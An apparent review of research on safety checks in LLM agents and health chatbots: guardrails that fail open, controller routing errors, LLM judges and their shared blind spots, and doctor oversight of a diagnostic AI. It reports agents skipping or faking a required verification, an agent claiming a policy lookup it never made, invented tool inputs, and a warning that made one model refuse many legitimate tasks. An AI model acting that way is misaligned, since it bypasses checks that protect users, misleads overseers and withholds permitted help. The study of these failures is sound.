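A check can also return no verdict because the service is down, the request times out or a setting is wrong. A system that fails open then continues as if the check had found nothing, while one that fails closed stops until the check works or a person decides. AutoGen's speaker fallback fails open when the auditor is an optional participant, and the verifier tested by Sah and colleagues failed open after three rejections.

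OpenAI also offers a separate library called Guardrails, which fails open by default. If a guardrail can't run, the library reports that it wasn't triggered. The documentation calls this "fail-safe mode", which is confusing because engineers usually use "fail-safe" for a system that goes into a safe state when something breaks. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable.

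If a check that fails open is unavailable for one turn in 1,000, its invocation rate falls only to 99.9%, which matters little next to an auditor that misses 10% of risky turns. A wrong setting is far worse because it can disable the check on every turn. The library's documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of what can go wrong. When OpenAI shut down the two models that Cho had used, any check that still called one of them stopped working. A system that failed open would have carried on without the check, and users would have seen nothing unusual. Developers can guard against this by regularly sending a test message that the check ought to block.

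Small details in the code can also determine whether a check blocks the right requests. In one of OpenAI's samples, a model judges whether a customer wants help with maths homework, and the code blocks the request only if the answer is a clear yes. If the model returned no answer, the request would go through. The check would fail closed if the code blocked everything except a clear no. Another version of this sample, in *Guardrails*, has the condition backwards, so it would block ordinary customers and let homework requests through. The error would occur every time, so a single test message would reveal it.

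When a support chatbot fails closed, its silence can hurt someone who has just asked for help. If a guardrail on an agent is triggered, the Agents SDK stops the run with an error and leaves the developer to decide what the user sees. OpenAI's blocking sample only prints a note for the developer. A mental health service would need to catch the error and send a fixed crisis message that doesn't depend on the broken check.

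## A customer service experiment with and without an external controller

AutoGen's selector and the handoffs in OpenAI's toolkit both rely on a model to choose the next step. A single model that talks to the customer can also make that choice itself, without a controller. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared the two approaches on simulated customer service calls. The version without a controller failed less often in all three domains tested.

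### One flowchart, two ways to follow it

The procedures were flowcharts, with 14 steps each for travel booking and Zoom technical support, and 55 for insurance claims. Some steps branched. For example, once a traveller had seen the options, the agent might confirm a choice, revise the options, answer a question or bring in a human. Both versions used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

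In the first version, LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as graphs, tracked the current step and added only that step's instructions to the prompt. At each branching point, the software made an extra model call to choose among the branches defined in code. Because a prompted model made this choice, the controller was prompt-based. In the second version, the prompt contained the whole flowchart and an instruction to work out which step the model had reached. The longest flowchart took up about 4,000 tokens.

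Claude Sonnet also played the customers, each with a scenario and a personality but no knowledge of the flowchart. Dennis and colleagues ran 200 conversations per version in each domain, or 1,200 in total. Claude Sonnet then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which version had produced it. One criterion, task success, measures whether the agent followed the procedure through to an end point. A score of 3 means the conversation got through the middle stages but then trailed off. Dennis and colleagues count any score of 3 or less as a failure.

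| Domain | Failures with controller | Failures without | Cost per conversation with controller | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 48 of 200 (24%) | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | $0.077 | $0.103 |
| Zoom support | 18 of 200 (9%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | $0.054 | $0.076 |
| Insurance claims | 34 of 200 (17%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | $0.174 | $0.223 |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. In travel booking, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 20 percentage points.

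Because Claude might prefer its own freer writing, Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. Average task success was still higher without the controller, by 0.17 to 0.27 points. Of the 15 comparisons (five criteria in three domains), 11 significantly favoured the single prompt and none favoured the controller. The single prompt's advantage in naturalness almost vanished, so Claude's preference on that criterion was probably a matter of taste.

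Dennis and colleagues report only average scores from GPT-4.1, not failure rates. GPT-4.1 was the more lenient judge in travel booking, where it gave the controller version an average of 4.69 for task success against Claude's 4.17, so it would probably have counted fewer than 48 failures there. The direction of the result looks reliable, but the exact percentages depend on the judge.

The single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the controller version, which made more model calls (17.3 per insurance claim against 10.0) but used a shorter prompt in each. The single prompt's extra cost was about 21 cents per avoided failure in travel booking, 26 cents in Zoom support and 41 cents in insurance, which is cheap if the alternative is a call to a human agent.

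### How one wrong branch ruins a conversation

The controller version of the travel agent sometimes jumped to a closing step before the customer had what he needed. At other times it looped between assessing the request and gathering information. In insurance, wrong choices at the branching points made the controller version skip whole phases or loop.

Dennis and colleagues describe how an early mistake spreads through an insurance claim:

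1. At intake, the controller misjudges the type of claim and takes the wrong branch.
2. The model receives instructions for the wrong type of claim and asks the wrong questions.
3. The answers lead to a wrong decision about coverage.
4. The claim is never resolved.

The model writing the replies can't easily correct this because its instructions cover only the current step. A model given the whole flowchart could detect at the second stage that the customer's answers don't fit, and go back.

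One of the printed conversations gets stuck in a loop. A customer has hit a deer and asks how long his claim will take. The agent gives him a timeline, but the controller then moves to a coverage step in which he is asked for details he has already provided, and the conversation never reaches a settlement.

The results allow a rough estimate of how often the controller chose badly. Travel conversations were about equally long in both versions, and the controller version made about two more model calls in each, so it made about two routing decisions per conversation. If every extra failure came from a wrong branch, about 7% of those decisions were wrong in travel and, by the same calculation, about 4% in insurance. The true rates would be lower if some failures had other causes, and higher if many wrong choices did no harm. Still, the estimates are close to the 5% of risky turns on which the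 hypothetical controller at the start failed to call the auditor.

Small error rates like these add up over a long procedure. In an example from *GraphFlow* (2026), ten independent calls each succeed 97% of the time, so all ten succeed in only about 74% of runs.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how errors spread by planting a mistake in the first stage of a chain of calculations run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the mistake was hard for the model to see, such as a corrupted earlier result, it spoiled an average of about one later stage in a three-stage chain and nearly five in a seven-stage chain. Retrying didn't help, because the fault was still there. When a tool openly failed, the model did the calculation itself and recovered every time. Some of the spread was inevitable, since each calculation depended on the one before. A customer service conversation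 has more chances to recover, because the customer can object to a wrong question.

Chen and colleagues chose their faults using a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which sorted the problems in more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes 65 types, and 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub have no counterpart among the original 14. The older taxonomy still draws finer distinctions about coordination between agents, the area most relevant to a controller.

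### The case for a single model

Dennis and colleagues argue that the controller itself causes the problem, because a model working from one step's instructions writes replies that suit that step but don't fit the conversation as a whole. The consistency scores support this, since both judges rated the single prompt higher in every domain. In insurance, GPT-4.1 gave the single prompt 4.93 and the controller system 4.35.

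The controller also adds errors that a single model can't make. It can misread the state of the conversation and fall back on a default branch. The conditions for two branches can both be true, or the instructions for the current step can conflict with the customer's latest message. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the toolkits date from a time when models needed more help, and that for well-defined tasks "the models may have outgrown the scaffolding".

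They limit this claim to capable models following a known procedure that fits in the prompt. They accept that a controller may still help weaker models, systems that combine different models, and agents that work with outside databases.

The experiment also changed two things at once. One version used a separate call to choose the branch and showed the model one step of the procedure at a time, while the other had no such call and showed the model the whole flowchart. Hiding the rest of the flowchart may have caused the first version's worse results. A third version, with the whole flowchart in the prompt and software tracking the current step, would have separated the two explanations.

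*Beyond IVR* (2026), however, compared two customer support agents and found that the one whose prompt changed with the workflow was more reliable than the one with a fixed prompt. Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the benefit of written reminders about the state of a task depended on the agent's ability, while code that blocked forbidden actions worked about equally well for all the agents.

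The single prompt is a sensible starting point for a strong model and a short procedure. A developer who already has a controller could first try showing the model the whole flowchart, which is a much smaller change than removing the controller.

### Claude as agent, customer and judge

All the customers were simulated, and the printed examples show how this can distort a comparison. In the Zoom example, a customer can't be heard in a meeting. Both agents told him to check the same microphone setting on his Mac. In the single-prompt conversation, the customer found the permission switched off and fixed the problem. In the other, he replied that the browser already had permission, and troubleshooting continued without success. The two agents gave the same advice to customers who turned out to have different problems, yet Dennis and colleagues credit the single-prompt agent with a better diagnosis.

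The travel example has a similar flaw. The simulated customer described €2,600 as the total budget for four people before "correcting" the agent, yet Dennis and colleagues blame the controller for not treating it as the amount per person.

Accidents like these should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they don't invalidate the failure rates. But they weaken the explanations Dennis and colleagues draw from individual conversations. The experiment also tested only one toolkit. Dennis and colleagues expect the same problems wherever a model chooses branches and sees one step at a time, which is plausible but untested.

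Nobody counted broken rules, which is the more serious gap for safety. Neither version had an independent auditor, and a high task success score means only that the judge thought the procedure had reached a proper end. In the deer example, the single-prompt agent tells the customer that it has confirmed his policy details. The experiment had no policy database, so the agent can't have looked anything up, which at a real insurer would be a skipped identity check. The judge still gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for task success.

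*CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service agents in regulated industries, illustrates the same problem using the example of a bank customer who disputes a payment. Two agents file identical disputes, but only one gives the customer a required notice. A check of the final records would pass both. A skipped safety audit is similarly hard to detect, because on most turns the conversation looks the same whether or not the audit took place.

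If the safety check is a step in the flowchart, the single model decides whether it has reached that step and then judges its own draft. But a developer can drop the controller and keep an auditor that code calls on every turn, as in Cho's simulation. The findings of Dennis and colleagues are therefore a reason to question the controller, but they are little evidence of whether the auditor is worth having.

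### Lost, repeated and looping messages

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one model, and models differ greatly in how well they route messages. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) tested routing in isolation by giving each of 25 agents a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Each agent had to send its message through a fixed network and get the decoded text back while passing on other agents' messages. Because the researchers knew the shortest route, software could detect every message that was misrouted, lost or repeated.

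They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found several distinct ways to fail:

- **Looping.** When the agents stood in a line, 83% of the messages from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, were duplicates.
- **Dropped requests.** Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family couldn't send several messages in one step. When several requests arrived together, they dealt with one and discarded the rest.
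- **Wasted messages.** GLM-5.2, the largest model, completed 91% of the agents' tasks in the line but sent twice as many messages as necessary.

The dropped requests are the most worrying of these for a safety auditor, because a controller with the same weakness might call only a planning agent when it should also call the auditor.

High averages can also hide the fact that nearly every run is incomplete. When GLM-5.2 could phrase its messages freely, 24 of the 25 agents in the line succeeded in each of three runs, so no run was complete. Requiring a fixed message format did not solve this, since seven of the 11 models did better on average with free text.

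Models completed far fewer runs when messages had to travel much further. When every message passed through one central agent, five models completed all their runs using the fixed format. In the line, only GLM-5.2 completed any, and it finished one in three. A support system with a central controller looks more like the first network, so a strong model would probably pass messages along reliably. However, the test used no closed models, and relaying coded text is much simpler than judging whether someone is in danger.

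### When the tools work and the agent fails

In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split between models in a factory setting. They tested a single agent choosing tools, not a controller choosing speakers, but both have to decide what to call and when to stop. The agent answered questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight showed the most tool wear. The researchers marked each answer against the tools' output, so any mistake had to come from the agent.

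Three Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini together answered 71 of 72 questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini together answered 19 of 36 correctly. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers reworded three of the questions in 27 ways.

Most of the failures happened because the software kept only the last weld that the agent had loaded, while the two weaker models often loaded all eight before reading any results. In nine of the 15 failures that the researchers traced, the agent then named the first weld on the list, an answer that looks reasonable to a technician. When the researchers turned off parallel tool calls, limiting the agent to one call per turn, GPT-4.1 went from 25 correct answers out of 60 to all 60.

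This is encouraging because one setting fixed the problem without a better model or a new prompt. But it also means that a routing test applies only to the exact setup the developer tested. Changing the model or a default could sharply alter how often a controller calls the auditor, and the developer couldn't tell by reading the prompt.

A high score can also hide faulty tool calls. In the main test, o4-mini gave 17 correct answers out of 18, but in one traced run it passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no inputs. The software rejected seven of its eight calls with an error, yet the agent still gave a definite answer. A developer could catch this by logging every call and its result, and could use the same kind of log to check whether a controller had called the auditor and what it did with the verdict.

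Replacing a weak model with keyword rules may only replace one source of errors with another. Chen and colleagues compared routers on 26 short cases, ten of which had missing or misleading labels. A router that relied on the labels got all ten wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got them all right, and so did a simple text-matching program that read the full task description. The cases were designed to defeat label matching, so it would do better on ordinary traffic. But for a mental health service, it is especially important to catch people who hint at suicide without using the expected words.

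### Agents that skip a required check

When a single model has the whole procedure in its prompt, whether the checks are followed also depends on that model. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained one task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

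One task is especially relevant to a safety check. The agent had to cancel a trip, but only if a verification tool first confirmed the traveller. The researchers had broken that tool, so the right response was to stop. Of the seven models whose behaviour they describe, five cancelled the trip anyway:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the verification.
- Claude Opus 4.7 never called the required tool. It read the user's account instead and treated that as verification.
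- Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 called the tool, received errors and went ahead. GPT-5.5 had tried five times.

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused. The other five models skipped the check, but Liu and colleagues picked this case because it was instructive, so the result doesn't estimate how often models skip checks in general. Opus 4.7 found a plausible substitute for the check, which is harder to spot in a transcript than an omission and is a reason for caution about relying on a more capable model. In another case, five of 11 models skipped a conversion step and so passed the wrong identifier to the verification tool.

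The models usually had the information they needed to stop. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that output. A controller could also read a clear sign of risk and continue with the ordinary conversation, and a longer history window would not fix that.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a strict warning to the prompt. It told the agent to check each request before acting, to refuse or ask if a check failed, and never to swap a required tool for another. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40% of pairs to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 37% to 58%. Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51%. It declined more of the tasks it should have declined, but it also held back on 41% of the legitimate ones, up from 19%. The warning made two careless models safer but made Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, much less useful, so a developer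 can't assume that a safety instruction tested on one model will suit another.

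## Health chatbots whose replies are checked by other models

Because models follow written rules so unevenly, some developers of health chatbots have other models check each reply, as the Responsible Agent does in Cho's simulation. Cho's results don't show what the checking achieved. *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it compares the replies of a chatbot, built to teach people about schizophrenia, with the checks switched on and off.

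The chatbot, CAFIbot, runs on GPT-4 and draws on a manual of about 12,000 words from a patient advocacy group. It can look up any of the manual's 28 sections and has to cite the ones it uses. It may go beyond the manual only for safe, uncontroversial information about managing schizophrenia. When it does, it must tell the user that the manual doesn't support the claim and encourage them to check it with a suitable authority.

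### Two layers of judges

Each reply goes through these steps:

1. CAFIbot drafts a reply.
2. Three preliminary judges read it, all running on the cheaper GPT-3.5. One compares the draft with the cited source, one looks for unsupported claims, and one checks the tone and whether the chatbot has slipped into another role, such as therapist. Each judge answers "accept", "warning" or "reject".
3. If all three accept, the user gets the reply. Otherwise a second set of judges, running on GPT-4, gives its own verdicts with reasons.
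4. If one of these chief judges rejects the draft, another GPT-4 agent rewrites it to fix the fault. If a chief judge only gives a warning, the draft isn't rewritten, but CAFIbot receives the criticism as a reminder for later turns.

Waaler and colleagues split the work among three judges because a single judge with the full list of criteria agreed less well with humans.

Code calls the three preliminary judges on every turn, but the stronger chief judges see a bad reply only if at least one preliminary judge flags it. Suppose the preliminary judges flag 80% of bad replies and the chief judges confirm 95% of those flags. Together they catch 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of bad replies. Perfect chief judges would raise this only to 80%, whereas preliminary judges that flagged 95% would raise it to about 90%. Having three preliminary judges doesn't help much, because each looks for a different fault and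 probably won't notice one that another has missed.

It makes sense for the first layer to flag too much, because the second layer can remove false alarms. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 such systems, describes this approach in the chatbot Clare R. Its developers deliberately made the filter over-flag potentially harmful content and left the decision to human reviewers.

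*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a newer design that also has two stages but checks the conversation for risk instead of checking a draft for faults. A lightweight classifier flags possible risk, and a second step verifies the flag before the chatbot receives guidance on how to respond. This significantly reduced the number of conversations in which the chatbot underreacted to a crisis, without making it overreact more often. Here too, the second step can't catch cases that the classifier misses.

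### Replies in conversations that were already drifting

To test the filter, Waaler and colleagues first talked to CAFIbot with the checks off until it began to drift from its role. GPT-4, playing the user, then continued from that point and pushed the chatbot further towards acting as an expert on social activism, social interaction or diet. Each role had three conversations of four questions with the filter on and three with it off, which gave 36 replies in each condition. Three people from the computer science department scored every reply from 0 to 4, and the median was the reply's final score.

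Only 3 of the 36 replies were acceptable with the filter off, compared with 29 with it on. The abstract misprints the second count as 7, which is the number that failed. Acceptable here means a score of 3 or more, although the abstract gives the threshold as 2. With a threshold of 2, the counts would be 8 and 30, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

Of the studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to measuring the whole process, from bad draft to corrected reply. Failures fell 79%, from 33 to 7. Some of this drop was probably due to the reminders, which may have prevented bad drafts later on, but Waaler and colleagues did not test the reminders and the rewrites separately.

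The filter kept all four replies acceptable in four of the nine conversations. If failures were independent, an 81% success rate per reply would produce about four such conversations, so there is no sign here that failures clustered, though nine conversations is a very small sample. Five conversations included at least one reply that scored 0. In three of them the chatbot later scored a 4, and in the other two the reply that scored 0 was the last one.

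The scoring weakens the result as evidence about safety. A reply gets the full 4 points if the manual supports it. An unsupported reply gets 2 points for disclosing the lack of support and 2 for encouraging the user to verify it, so CAFIbot can give detailed advice outside its role and still score 4 by adding both disclaimers. The rewriting agent's repairs include adding missing disclaimers. The experiment therefore shows that the filter makes the chatbot more honest about its sources, which is valuable, but not that it stops harmful advice. CAFIbot also had an early version of a rule for referring suicidal or psychotic users to emergency help, but none of the three roles tested it.

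The same person wrote the prompts and designed the test, and the judges' prompts had been tuned on examples that included similar conversations. Waaler and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that the filter may do worse elsewhere.

CAFIbot was also asked ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia to check for false alarms. The filter flagged two of the replies, giving one a warning and rewriting the other. Most of the raters agreed with the filter both times, so neither counted as a false alarm. But because only eight replies needed no correction, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 30%.

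The experiment dates from May 2024, and both models are now badly outdated. A small current model would be a much better preliminary judge than GPT-3.5, and many developers could afford to drop the first layer and run a strong judge on every reply.

### How well judges recognise psychological harm

CAFIbot's judges mostly checked whether the chatbot kept to its sources and its role. Luo and Laban (2026), in *DialogGuard*, tested whether newer models can recognise harm itself. Their judges looked for five kinds of harm in a chatbot's reply: privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. Psychological harm covers replies that cause distress or threaten a person's sense of worth. The judges scored each kind of harm 0 for no concern, 1 for a mild risk or 2 for a clear violation.

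Luo and Laban compared four ways of arranging the judges:

- **Single judge.** One model reads the conversation and gives a score.
- **Correction.** A first judge gives a score and its reasons. A second judge sees both and gives its own score, and the result is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the first judge.
- **Debate.** One model argues that the reply is harmful and another that it is safe, for up to two rounds. A third model scores the debate several times, and the median counts.
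- **Voting.** The same judge scores the reply 10, 20 or 40 times with some randomness, and the majority wins.

The test replies came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of chatbot answers that people have labelled as safe or harmful. Luo and Laban used 200 harmful and 200 safe replies for each kind of harm. The table gives the percentage that each arrangement classified correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge. The last column gives the better result from two older methods, a list of suspicious phrases and a small language classifier.

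| Harm | Single judge | Correction | Debate | Voting (20 votes) | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 79.5 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| Discrimination | 89.0 | 96.0 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 76.5 |
| Manipulation | 77.0 | 80.0 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 61.0 |
| Psychological harm | 76.5 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Insults | 78.0 | 86.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 80.5 |

Correction beat the single judge on every kind of harm, by between 2.5 and 8 percentage points. Voting hardly changed the results, even with 40 votes. Repeated votes only correct mistakes that a judge makes occasionally, so most of these errors were probably consistent. Debate was the least accurate of the four arrangements on every kind of harm. On insults, the small classifier beat every arrangement except correction, although Luo and Laban write that all the LLM judges did substantially better than the older methods.

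It isn't clear that the second judge caused the improvement. Luo and Laban varied the first judge's weight from 0 to 1 and found only mild changes in how well the scores matched the human labels. At a weight of 1, the second judge's score doesn't count, so if the results are about as good there, the benefit may come from asking the first judge to write out its reasons, which the single judge doesn't have to do. A single judge that explains itself would take less compute than two judges, and Luo and Laban could easily have included it in the comparison.

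An earlier version of *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) gives more detail about the errors. On psychological harm, the judges missed almost no harmful replies but raised many false alarms. The single DeepSeek judge flagged 99% of the harmful replies, and its accuracy implies that it also flagged 46% of the safe ones. Correction lowered the false alarm rate to 39%, while debate raised it to 63%. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, debate flagged 93% of the safe replies, too many for it to be useful as a filter.

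These rates would be a serious problem in a live chatbot. If one draft in 100 were harmful, only about 2.5% of the drafts flagged by the correction arrangement would actually be harmful, and the software would send about 40% of all drafts for an unnecessary rewrite. However, the judges are better at ranking replies than classifying them. Given one harmful and one safe reply, the correction scores put them in the right order about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Acting only on higher scores would probably remove many false alarms but miss some harmful replies.

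For now, DialogGuard looks more useful for testing a chatbot before launch, which is one of the uses Luo and Laban recommend. Twelve practitioners, including clinical psychologists, tried it, and one called it "a safety spell-check for my prompts". Luo and Laban present it as a tool to support human decisions, not as an automatic moderator.

Another LLM judge showed a similar bias towards caution. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared its ratings with those of clinicians who assessed how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. When they disagreed, the judge most often reported a high potential for harm where the clinicians reported best practice. It is better to err towards caution than to miss harm, provided that a warning from the judge leads to further review rather than a worse reply.

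The near-perfect detection rate on psychological harm should also be treated with caution. The test replies were in English, came from single exchanges and weren't specific to mental health. They tested only whether judges can recognise harm in what a reply contains, so a kind reply that fails to ask about suicide might pass all five checks.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges were fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges often disagreed about the same output, and their consistency varied with the language and style of the text. Medical advice is also regulated, so auditors may be least reliable on the replies that a health chatbot most needs them to check.

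Even a single LLM judge may reach different verdicts on the same conversation. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) ran a judge three times on 294 mental health conversations, with some randomness in its output, and the final outcome changed in 10.2% of them. A layer of rules written with clinicians did no better, at 12.6%, because it relied on a model to extract the facts to which the rules applied. The rules still gave the same verdict in 71.5% of the conversations where an extracted fact changed.

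### Judges that share the writer's blind spots

Most of the replies in the DialogGuard test came from Meta's Llama models, while the judges were models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba (Qwen). The results may therefore overstate how well an auditor would check replies written by the same model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* gives a similar warning about GPT-based judges that score clinical text from GPT models.

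Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a different model gives only partial protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture, and that the overlap was larger among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A stronger auditor will usually still catch more errors in total, but as models improve, the writer and the auditor will have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

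This may even hold for other kinds of judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Errors here are disagreements with human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the shared errors would come from a gap in the instructions, and a clearer rubric would fix them.

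Most of this evidence comes from models that judge the same fixed material. Gorbett and colleagues, who ran experiments of this kind, note that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing. No one yet knows how much a counselling chatbot's errors overlap with its auditor's. A developer could measure this by having clinicians label a sample of the chatbot's drafts, including those the auditor approved.

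The information an auditor is given may matter more than which model does the auditing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Across seven benchmarks, this made more difference than the choice of judge. Most worryingly, when a system revised its answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't been given the material the answers had to respect, the answers ended up worse than the originals. On instruction-following tasks, they got worse with every round, even when the judge had been given the user's request. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, but their conclusion is plausible and easy to act on. CAFIbot's design fits it well, since one judge gets the cited passage along with the draft. An auditor given only the latest draft, without the warning signs from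 earlier in the conversation, is in the same position as the badly informed judge.

### A guardrail against individual medical advice

An auditor may do better with one narrow rule than with a broad idea such as psychological harm. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE that interviews patients but leaves individual medical advice to a doctor. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, including recommended tests, drugs and lifestyle changes.

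In the system Vedadi and colleagues describe, one agent takes the patient's history, asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, then summarises what the patient said and invites corrections. Its prompt forbids individual advice, but they considered this insufficient because a worried patient may press for an answer and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A separate guardrail agent therefore screens every reply before it is sent and rewrites any that contain advice, with up to three attempts per turn. Anyone who copies this design also has to decide what happens after a third failure. The verifier that Sah and colleagues tested let the last attempt through.

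Both agents run on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. To test whether it could recognise medical advice, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The three agreed on 80% of the turns. The researchers treated the average ratings of the two students who agreed most as correct, and the model matched them 96% of the time.

That figure is probably optimistic. The target came from the pair with the highest agreement, so it is more consistent than medical opinion is, and the researchers had tuned the guardrail's prompt on the same conversations. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, so if few turns contained advice, a model could score well and still miss much of it. With about 13 turns per conversation, independent errors on 4% of turns would produce at least one wrong verdict in roughly 41% of conversations.

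The main trial used 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Each case was run with g-AMIE and with two groups of clinicians working under the same rule. One group was early-career doctors, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, but they followed scripts that required them to raise concerns and ask about one anyway.

g-AMIE kept to the rule in 90.0% of cases, or 54 of 60. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants managed 91.7% and the doctors 71.7%. With 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for g-AMIE runs from about 80% to 95%. The raters never judged that it had "definitely" given advice, and the borderline cases were mild. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When another patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, it acknowledged the worry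 and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

This is a good result, but the guardrail agent may not account for all of it. None of the trial's three groups tested g-AMIE without its guardrail, so the trial can't separate the effect of the check from the effect of the prompt. Also, a single rater judged each conversation, on a question the medical students had often disagreed about. The clinicians had not been trained to work in this unusual way, and Vedadi and colleagues caution against using the results to compare them with the AI.

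Gemini 2.0 Flash also rated the conversations. It favoured g-AMIE over the clinicians on avoiding medical advice more strongly than the human raters did. This could be because Gemini and g-AMIE fail to recognise the same kinds of medical advice, though Gemini may also have judged the clinicians too harshly.

Withholding advice didn't make the interviews worse. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on each case's checklist, against 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians.

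### What the doctor's review added

After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor doesn't have to be present during the interview, and reviewing took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study.

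This arrangement guarantees that a licensed doctor sees every diagnosis before the patient does, but the doctor's edits may not improve it. The reviewing doctors approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent doctors then compared the notes before and after editing. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases (6.7%) and reduced it in about 13 (21.7%). In 43.3% of cases, the independent doctors thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately.

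The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved the recommendations for follow-up. They often added advice on when to seek more urgent care, which the quality scores may not fully capture. However, they had no specific training for the task, and in interviews they described the editing as mentally demanding. When g-AMIE's first diagnosis was good, a change was more likely to make it worse than better. A doctor's signature does not necessarily make up for a weak auditor, so the doctor's review needs testing like any other check.

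Having a doctor read the transcript afterwards also works only if the patient can wait. Someone with a sore knee can, but someone who has just mentioned suicide needs the right reply at once.

In two trials with real people, staff supervised the conversations live. In the first, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment in Boston while a doctor watched over a video call. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, so the true rate of such stops is probably below 3%. One doctor did speak up to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, another to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

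This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, so the trial did not test g-AMIE's guardrail. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. One such patient still got past this exclusion because the reason recorded for the appointment wasn't what the patient wanted to discuss. Users may not state their subject in advance, so even a health chatbot meant for other complaints needs a plan for someone in distress.

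The other trial tested Therabot, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians supervised all of its replies, and staff stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice, according to a review by Olisaeloka and colleagues. Most of the 21 systems in the review had no human monitoring during use. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that people could check every conversation at scale, and suggest using classifiers to pick out the risky ones for human review.

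## ChatGPT and a recovery chatbot that reroute risky messages

The health chatbots above check a reply after a model has written it. A system can also act earlier, by screening the user's message and choosing which model will answer. ChatGPT began doing this in September 2025, and so does Suzy, a newer chatbot for people recovering from drug and alcohol problems. Screening makes it more likely that a suitable model writes the reply, but it can't catch a bad reply because it happens before the reply is written.

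### How ChatGPT's safety routing developed

ChatGPT already had a router, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that after an outcry from users, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing and brought back an older model, GPT-4o.

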